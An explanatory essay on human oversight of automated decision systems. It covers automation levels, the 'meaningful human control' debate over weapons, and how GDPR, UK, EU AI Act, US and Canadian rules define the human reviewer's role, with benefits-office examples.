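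Schemes differ in who may change how much the machine does. If only the person can, they keep full authority but must notice that they need help when they have the least attention to spare. If the machine can, it may respond to the number of targets, the operator's mistakes, or physical signs of overload such as changes in heart rate. As a compromise, the machine can propose the change and the person can decide whether to accept it, but this adds another decision to an already heavy load.

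Measuring overload is difficult. De Winter and Dodou describe a system that estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, and delayed messages to the driver accordingly. They doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory, where many other things affect drivers, and they say the same of many newer allocation models.

The case for letting the machine take over is strongest when the person may be unable to respond at all. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability theory to argue that such takeovers can be justified. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how an argument of this type can work. A fighter is diving towards the ground and the pilot has not reacted to a warning. Let *p* be the probability that the pilot is unconscious or unaware. Taking over makes sense if

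*p* × cost of a crash > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary takeover

If a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as interrupting a pilot who had the dive under control, the aircraft should take over whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1 percent. Benefits software might similarly be allowed to suspend a payment when an official has not answered an alert. If a wrongful suspension does three times as much harm as letting an overpayment continue for another week, the software should act only if the chance of an overpayment exceeds 75 percent. Both thresholds come from the same formula, and both depend on correct estimates of the probabilities and harms and on agreement about whose losses count.

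A takeover can go wrong even when the reason for it is good. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which operators came into conflict over authority with an automated system. The operators kept doing what they had been doing, and their attention narrowed. A person in that state may keep giving commands without realising that the machine is now pursuing a different goal. An indicator light is unlikely to alert an operator who has stopped looking at that part of the screen.

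Returning control to a person can also cause problems. When the computer handed back a task on the MIT arm, the operator's control stick could be in a different position from the arm, so the system needed a separate step to align them. The official who takes over a half-processed claim has a similar difficulty, because the software may have resolved some discrepancies and left others open. Unless the software records which ones it resolved, the official has to start again or trust work that nobody has checked.

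### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy to guide design. The board thought that levels focused attention on the computer, although the system's success depended on how the computer and its supervisor worked together. It also argued that a system has no single level of autonomy. For example, a surveillance drone might fly its route automatically while an operator points the camera and a commander decides whether to follow a vehicle. This division of tasks may change when the drone loses its radio link or moves from searching to tracking.

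The board proposed asking which decisions people should make and which computers should make for a particular capability, and how that split should vary across the phases of a mission and the ranks of a command. Designers would also have to state their trade-offs, such as accepting less predictable behaviour in return for a faster response. A scale of levels doesn't encourage designers to consider these questions, and it can make the highest level look like the goal.

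Another objection is that a single scale treats automation and human control as opposites. In the DARPA competition, the winning team's hose script made the robot more automatic than one an operator steers by hand, but the operator could still control it.

Defenders of the scales can answer part of this criticism with the model of 2000, which sets a level of automation for each stage. Designers can apply it to each function separately, so it can describe a drone that navigates alone but leaves the choice of target to a person. Defenders also argue that researchers can use levels to make testable predictions. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at coping when the automation failed. The losses were greatest when automation moved from analysing information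 to choosing actions. Designers can use that finding, which would have been hard to state without some way of ranking systems.

Researchers dispute how far the levels of automation framework applies outside the laboratory. David Kaber, an engineer who had worked on levels of automation, questioned the framework's assumptions in the opening paper of a journal issue described in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in print, agreeing with much of his criticism of the evidence. They accepted that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and called for research on the problems that designers of real systems face.

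Government documents still use the scales anyway. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low but adds that users should have an active role at every level. The UK Government's 2024 note, written 12 years after the board's report, still places decisions on a single scale from human-only to machine-only. Such a scale gives officials a common shorthand for comparing many systems quickly.

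The shorthand is safest when it describes one function at one stage and the workload is stated too. A contract that requires "level 6" for missile launches would permit the system described earlier whether its operator has ten seconds or two seconds for each decision.

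## When is human control meaningful?

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light comes on. The system has a human in the loop because it cannot fire until the person acts, but the person knows nothing about the target or why the light came on. They use this case to show what the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude. An official who clicks "approve" on every case the software sends is in much the same position.

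Under the standard of meaningful human control, a person's presence counts as control only if they can understand and shape the outcome. Campaigners first demanded it for weapons. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have since tried to work out what it requires, including in civilian settings.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that seeks tighter legal controls on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet according to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. Such a system would be lawful, according to the note, as long as it properly applied the laws of war.

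Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the minister's promise meant little unless the government defined the control it had in mind. Even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets certain parameters for its mission, and Article 36 did not think that was enough. It proposed three requirements:

- Operators and planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
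- A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the result.

These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several targets, but a weapon is no longer under meaningful control if it moves on to further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

Article 36 also wanted a person to make the judgment even if software improved. The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula determines what counts as excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgment. In Article 36's view, the law draws its force from people who could break it and choose to comply. Article 36 (2016) later reduced its case to two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with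 no human control, and that pressing a fire button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not substantive control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly, and by May 2014 it was a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, feared that without a definition it would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. They examined how armed forces already used weapons and proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

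This version is more permissive than Article 36's. It allows automatic missile defences that a crew supervises without approving each shot, and it allows a pilot to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Like the person watching the light, the pilot depends entirely on sensors and computers, but the pilot combines their readings with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation to judge whether to fire. One person does not need to know everything. If a planner chooses the target and a pilot releases the bomb, each is responsible for their own part.

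### Tracking and tracing

Neither list explains why its elements amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an answer in the philosophy of moral responsibility. They started from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A potent drug may stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing may mean that the process is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

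Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. This partly depends on how the system would respond in situations that have not occurred. If a commander wants a weapon to hold fire when children are present, it must detect children whenever they are there and not report them when they are absent. It must also behave differently if the commander's reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfection, and they accept that someone has to decide how reliable the response must be.

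A system can get every answer right and still fail this test. In one example, image-recognition software learned to distinguish wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Benefits software could have the same fault if it learned to associate overpayments with a feature that happened to be common in past cases.

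The reasons can belong to the operator, a designer, a legislator or someone else involved in creating or using the system, so anyone applying the test has to decide whose reasons count. Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon, which is why the commander is culpable.

Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who helped design or use the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

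The same person has to meet both requirements. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, even though each group meets one requirement and nobody intends any misuse.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

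Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of people and technology, but an agency also has to know whether the person overseeing a system can do the job. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

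The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option". The overseer also needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. A third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, who may lack this because the job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. The overseer also needs fitting intentions, because a racist who supervises university admissions software could use real power and good information to make its results worse.

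According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who wants to do the job properly. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing an AI system, offers some support for a link between choice and responsibility. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding is about how people perceived their own role, so it cannot confirm that the four conditions make oversight effective.

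### Three test cases

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same arrangement. The table shows how they apply to the person pressing the button and to two other invented cases. In one, a commander sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles within a set area for two hours, and jamming then cuts the link. In the other, a caseworker can accept a proposed benefit reduction with one click, but must write a report for every override and receives a lower performance rating for overriding often.

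| Condition | Button-presser | Commander who loses contact | Penalised caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Depends on what turns the light on | Depends on how the drone responds to changes | Fails if good reasons to override rarely change the result |
| Tracing | Not to the presser, but perhaps to a commander or designer | Yes, if the commander understood the drone's limits | Perhaps to the manager who set the penalty |
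| Causal power | Yes, by not pressing | Only before the link fails | Yes, if overrides take effect |
| Epistemic access | No | Limited after the link fails | Yes, if the evidence is on file |
| Self-control | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless the penalty amounts to coercion |
| Fitting intentions | Possibly | Yes | At risk from the penalty |

The button-presser knows too little to be an overseer. The weapon could still pass the tests of tracking and tracing if the light came on only for hostile missiles and a commander who understood the system had accepted responsibility for using it. The commander would then control the weapon, and the button-presser would add nothing. An agency that cited the button-presser as its safeguard would be describing what delegates in Geneva have called "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish explain the term as including people who have little or no real influence,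 mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame.

Theorists disagree about the commander's case. Article 36 would probably reject the arrangement, because the drone may make several attacks without anyone considering each one. Some scholars insist that a person must decide shortly before every attack, while the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space to the attack, but they do not think that procedures alone can secure it. A rule can require commanders to assess a weapon without ensuring that they are able to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that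 place, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

After the link fails, the drone is still tracking the commander's reasons if it would hold fire when a column of ambulances entered the area, but not if it would attack them. The commander could have reduced the risk of such an attack by choosing empty desert far from any road or hospital, much as separate lanes could keep driverless cars away from cyclists. For Sterz and colleagues, setting a system's parameters can be part of oversight, so the commander may have been an effective overseer before launch and can still be responsible for the decision to launch. But nobody can correct the drone after the link fails, so while a government could truthfully say that a commander had controlled the operation, it would be misleading to add that someone was supervising it.

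Like the button-presser, the caseworker can refuse, but the caseworker also knows enough to judge when to do so. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and an override that takes an hour of paperwork is a real option. They expect such burdens to affect the overseer's intentions, because overseers who must file a report after each override, and doubt that they could explain one, may let bad results stand. They see a similar risk when the overseer has a second role with conflicting goals, such as clearing a backlog. A severe enough penalty, such as dismissal, might also undermine self-control, since Fischer and Ravizza treat coercive threats as an excuse.

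On this account, a caseworker who lacks only fitting intentions still meets the three conditions for moral responsibility, so an office can discourage overrides and leave the caseworker responsible for not making them. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, so the manager who designed the penalty can be responsible as well. Tracing also points to the manager, provided the manager knows how often the software is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could encourage the right intentions. That seems unlikely to help much while the office still marks caseworkers down for disagreeing with the software.

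### Is the standard too vague?

Boardman and McNeish report that several states, and the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, consider meaningful human control too ambiguous for law or policy. If nobody can say how much knowledge or time is enough, a government can claim to comply and no inspector can prove otherwise.

Sterz and colleagues reply that they are vague on purpose, because different systems call for different levels of knowledge and power. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of admissions software may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. This explains why a general theory cannot set one threshold, but they leave open what the threshold should be in any particular case. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* makes a similar concession about its own list.

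Others reply by defining meaningful control more specifically. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, want the debate to move from defining autonomous weapons to specifying what control over them requires. They derive the operator's obligations from the laws of war, the need to assign responsibility and respect for human dignity. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes assessing a weapon by time, geography and discernment. A NATO research team set out six dimensions: the person's freedom of choice, influence over the system, time to act, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do.

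An inspector can measure some of these, for example by timing an operator's decisions or asking the operator to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar scenarios. Tracking is harder to verify because a good record doesn't prove it, but testers can check whether the system relies on irrelevant features, such as the snow behind a husky in a photo. Intentions are even harder to verify, although an inspector can find out whether an office penalises overrides. The objection is therefore strongest against the phrase on its own. A regulator could enforce a version with stated thresholds, but it would have to choose and defend them.

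### Does it ask more of machines than of older weapons and offices?

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown stone cannot be recalled. They argued that because most accepted weapons fail this standard, it reveals little about what autonomy changes.

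Horowitz and Scharre propose requiring adequate rather than complete information. People can control a missile that they cannot recall if they understand how it will behave and where it may go wrong. This standard also helps explain why autonomous weapons might require more information. Someone throwing a stone has to predict where it will land, while the commander of an autonomous weapon also has to predict which targets it will select. Horowitz and Scharre note that a malfunction could lead such a weapon to attack many wrong targets.

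Long use of a weapon by armed forces does not prove that people control it adequately. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised air defences among the existing systems under meaningful control, but they also cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of the accountability gap that meaningful control is supposed to close.

A similar objection is that, long before AI, officials had to refuse claims when an applicant's income was slightly above a limit, with no power to make an exception. But legislators chose that limit for reasons they could state, and an applicant can read it and argue that it is unfair. A score may depend on a pattern that nobody chose and that the official cannot explain. If a paper-based office's decisions are just as hard to explain, or its staff approve whatever they are given, the tracking and tracing conditions count against it too. This is consistent, because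 the theory behind the two conditions was originally about people.

### Is "the loop" the wrong idea?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" confuses receiving information with exercising control. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" passes on news and does not normally expect them to act. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. Wilson and colleagues say that decision systems have no such return path. For example, a benefit decision may use information from an employer, a bank and a tax office, but the decision is not routinely sent back to any of them.

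They accept the word for systems that learn from people's corrections but do not count such training as oversight. Their term "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", means using such language to make a system look as good as possible. They recommend asking whether the person takes part in training or in decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence of that effect.

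Even if this criticism is correct, the phrase can still distinguish a system that waits for approval from one that goes ahead unless stopped. Agencies can also build a return path by using overturned decisions to correct the records and rules that produced them. But the phrase does not describe what the person knows or wants, and the person pressing the button is in the loop by the strictest definition. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) had already warned that placing a person in or on the loop does not alone ensure meaningful control.

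These accounts all focus on the people who design, command or operate the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that this leaves out the person whose life the decision affects. A caseworker could meet all four conditions while the claimant had no chance to understand or question the result. Tracking covers the claimant's interests only if someone who designs or runs the system treats them as relevant. The claimant needs separate rights, such as the right to an explanation and to an appeal, to raise reasons that everyone inside the office has missed.

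## What must the human do under the rules for civilian government?

Some of the rights a claimant needs against a benefits office, such as the right to challenge a decision, already exist in law. The rules differ on when those rights apply and what the official must do. In data protection law, whether special protections apply depends on a person's involvement in the decision. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, even when a person makes every final decision. In the United States and Canada, the requirements depend first on how seriously a decision affects someone.

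### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In a benefits case, this is normally the department.

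As an exception, a controller may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A government department will usually need legal authorisation, because a benefit claimant has no contract with the state and is hardly free to refuse consent. The authorising law must also protect the person's rights.

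The word "solely" left a loophole. A controller could have an official click on every result and argue that the decision was no longer solely automated. Organisations could also split the work, so that one produced a score and another formally decided. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. On that view, nobody had to explain the score to her, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how the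 score was calculated.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller can break the rule even if nobody has complained. Where national law authorises an automated decision, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

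For a government, the ruling means that placing an official after the software may not be enough, because what matters is how much the official's decision depends on the software's output. But the court did not say how often an official would have to depart from a score before reliance stopped being strong. Its reasoning also rested partly on the fact that two organisations were involved and neither could give the woman a full explanation. That part of the reasoning does not apply to a department that scores its own claims, so it is less certain how far the ruling reaches inside a single agency.

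Governments also have more freedom to automate decisions when they look for fraud. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Such a law must still follow the regulation's general principles, including accuracy and using no more data than necessary.

A data protection authority can order a controller to stop unlawful processing. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each member state decides whether its public bodies can face fines. People can claim compensation through the courts.

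### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

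The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

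Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. To fully automate a decision using these data, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. This matters for disability benefits because claims usually contain medical information.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which cases qualify. They could use this power to rule out a cursory click or to declare a light check sufficient. For now, the most detailed account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In draft guidance published in March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator lists five things a human reviewer should do or have:

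- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as human involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. In one ICO example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has repeatedly been late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

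The draft also narrows what counts as a decision by software. When a business chooses which payment cards to accept, the business has made the decision and its software only applies the rule. By the same reasoning, software that rejects applicants above a fixed income limit might fall outside the new articles, while a model that estimates someone's risk of fraud would fall within them.

The ICO's criteria overlap with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but set no minimum time for a review. An official with two minutes per household could have all the necessary training and authority and still be unable to consider the relevant data. That should fail the test under the draft, but an investigator would have to check workloads as well as job descriptions to discover it.

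Much of this restates earlier advice. The ICO's report on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, notes that the regulator's guidance had long excluded token gestures and rubber-stamping. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations have applied that advice inconsistently. In August 2026, Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance was due that summer and that a statutory code would probably not take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. The ICO can already enforce the articles with orders and fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

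### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the "deployer", which uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design high-risk systems and their interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

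The article then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. They must first be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results. For example, if a benefits model makes more mistakes about people with irregular earnings, the official needs to know this before relying on the model.

The provider must also enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty is unusual because a provider can include a warning or a training module but cannot control how many cases an office gives its staff. A person may know about the bias and still defer to the machine. The scholar Ben Green argues more broadly that people often cannot perform the oversight that such rules assign to them.

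The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Suppose a model gives a claim a score of 80. This could mean that the claim has an 80 percent chance of containing an overpayment, or that it looks riskier than 80 percent of the others. If only 2 percent of claims contain an overpayment, a claim could have the second kind of score and still very probably be correct. An official who confused the two would suspect many households without good reason.

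The official must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, they must be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, and the system must halt in a safe state. For a benefits system, a safe state would presumably mean that payments continued, because freezing every pending payment would harm claimants even if it were safe from an engineering standpoint.

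The overseer has these abilities, but the article does not require using them on every file. A department could have a system that its officials can override but never do. The article requires more for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified it, each with the necessary competence, training and authority.

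The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Police and border agencies are among the most likely government users of this technology, so this exception could remove the check from many of the cases it might otherwise cover.

Under Article 26, an agency that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and give them the support they need. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. It must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

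*Authority* is probably the hardest of these words to apply. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary, takes it to mean that the overseer can overrule the system without asking permission, and argues that someone whose manager reviews each override as an exception lacks that authority. A court might not agree that such reviews remove it, since managers have legitimate reasons to look at unusual decisions. But on the commentary's reading, an office that gives caseworkers lower ratings for overriding often would break the Act even if its software had an override button.

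These duties are not yet enforceable. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. After those dates, a provider or deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. As with the GDPR, member states decide to what extent their own public bodies can be fined.

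### The United States and Canada

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply its minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. That definition applies whether or not a person signs the decision, so an agency cannot take a system out of the category just by adding a reviewer.

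For these systems, an agency must train the people who use the AI and provide human oversight, including a way to intervene. It must also have a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm, where practicable. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, which examines the memorandum's effect on healthcare, people harmed by a high-impact decision should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, without unnecessary paperwork. The memorandum does not specify how long a reviewer should spend or what evidence they should see.

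An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system until it can, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can do so if compliance would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must publish their waivers with reasons, and must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Outsiders can then see which systems an agency classes as high-impact and which practices it has waived. But an inventory entry is the agency's own account, and it cannot establish that a reviewer has the time or knowledge to correct the machine.

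Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 for federal departments, ties the human's role to the impact of the decision. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Level I covers easily reversed decisions with little or no impact, while Level IV covers decisions with very high impacts that may be permanent.

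At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at defined points and a person must make the final decision. The directive covers technology that either assists or replaces an official. Departments must tell clients how to challenge a decision. The Treasury Board enforces the directive within government, through its powers over departments.

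The Canadian approach has the advantage that an official can tell from the level whether a person must decide. Its weak point is the questionnaire, because the department that wants to use the system also answers the questions. The rule that a person must make the final decision is also easy to satisfy on paper because, unlike the ICO's criteria, it doesn't cover what that person does before deciding.

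### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose the benefits model from the earlier example ranks its 100,000 claims by risk of overpayment and sends the top 2,000 to investigators. In one version, payments continue while an investigator reads the file and decides whether to reduce the award. In another, the software suspends payment as soon as a claim enters the top 2,000, and an investigator reviews the claim within a month. The table assumes that each set of rules applies to the department.

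| Rules | Payment continues until an investigator decides | Software suspends payment immediately |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies if the ranking largely determines a significant outcome | Applies, so the department needs a law that authorises suspension and protects claimants |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards do not apply to the reduction if the investigator's involvement is meaningful | Safeguards apply, with extra conditions for health data |
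| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably high-risk, so staff must be able to oversee the model | High-risk, with the same oversight duties |
| M-25-21 | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for a significant action | High-impact, with human oversight and a route of appeal |
| Canadian directive | Applies, and the investigator supplies the final human decision | At level III or IV, a person must decide on the suspension |

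Most of the rules also apply to the suspension version, but they lead to different results. A Canadian department with a level III system would have to involve a person before the suspension. A UK department could let the software act first, provided it gave the claimant the required safeguards and met any conditions for sensitive data. The investigator's review a month later would not make the suspension a human decision under the ICO's draft, because the household would already have lost the money. A later review can give the claimant a remedy, but the claimant may be unable to pay the rent in the meantime. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to pursue welfare debts, shows the danger of leaving claimants to disprove the machine's result.

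The version in which payments continue is harder to classify. If investigators reduce 1,900 of the 2,000 awards, an EU court might infer that they draw strongly on the ranking. But an accurate model could produce the same figure even if every investigator judged the records independently. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what investigators examined and whether they would have reduced a similar award without seeing the rank.

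A UK regulator would look more directly at the investigators' work. If the investigators had the time, information and authority to consider every file properly, the reduction would not count as solely automated. The claimant would then lose the safeguards in Article 22C but keep the ordinary right to appeal against a benefit decision. Under the AI Act and M-25-21, careful review would not release the department from its other duties. The record of human involvement is therefore particularly important in the UK, because a department that overstated its investigators' role would also be denying claimants their safeguards.

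The earlier decision to select a claim for investigation is solely automated, because nobody reviews individual claims before the model selects them. Whether data protection law restricts this decision depends on whether an investigation significantly affects the claimant. Someone who has to send in a payslip may hardly notice, but months of questions might be far more damaging to a claimant with a serious mental illness. The ICO recognises in its draft that similar decisions can affect people differently. If an organisation cannot reliably tell who will be significantly affected, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

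The AI Act raises a similar question about selection. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A department could argue that a model that only orders a queue does none of these things, because selecting a file is not evaluating eligibility. A court may eventually have to settle that. The department would have a weaker argument under the Act's exemption for some systems that perform preparatory tasks. That exemption excludes systems that profile people, and ranking claimants by their predicted risk probably qualifies as profiling.

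In the United States, the human's duties may depend on who runs the programme. M-25-21 binds federal agencies, but states administer unemployment insurance and food assistance. A state could use the same model without following the memorandum, although other federal and state laws would still apply.

### What UK officials say happens

Legal duties help claimants only if staff know about them and have time to follow them. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and technical specialists about AI in the UK public sector between June and August 2025. They focused on local councils and services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. The interviews took place before the new data protection articles came into force, and most of the tools participants discussed were general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's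 Copilot.

Participants described colleagues who relied too heavily on AI output without thinking it through. One said a social worker had used Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. The social worker caught the error because she read the summary. Otherwise, the participant said, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

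The same incident shows a limit of the UK test. A summary is probably not a decision as the ICO uses the term, and the social worker would have made the decision about care herself. The special safeguards for automated decisions would therefore be unlikely to apply, even though a false summary could have changed the outcome. Reviewers can formally meet the legal test while relying on an incorrect account of the case.

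Some participants wanted stricter limits than the law imposes. One said their organisation did not believe AI should currently make decisions affecting benefit payments or claims. Others worried more about delay, and argued that refusing to provide approved tools drove staff to unapproved ones. One participant reported that more than a thousand users a month accessed ChatGPT on a council's network, and several said staff had put sensitive case notes into public AI models.

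Training fell well short of ICO or AI Act standards. Participants said that staff taught themselves or copied colleagues. One described the responsible AI policy as long-winded, full of jargon and buried where staff would not find it. Another doubted that having a policy changed how people used the tools. Councils also depended on suppliers, who did not always act promptly on requests for changes. An official who finds a fault may therefore have the authority to reject an output but no way to correct the system.

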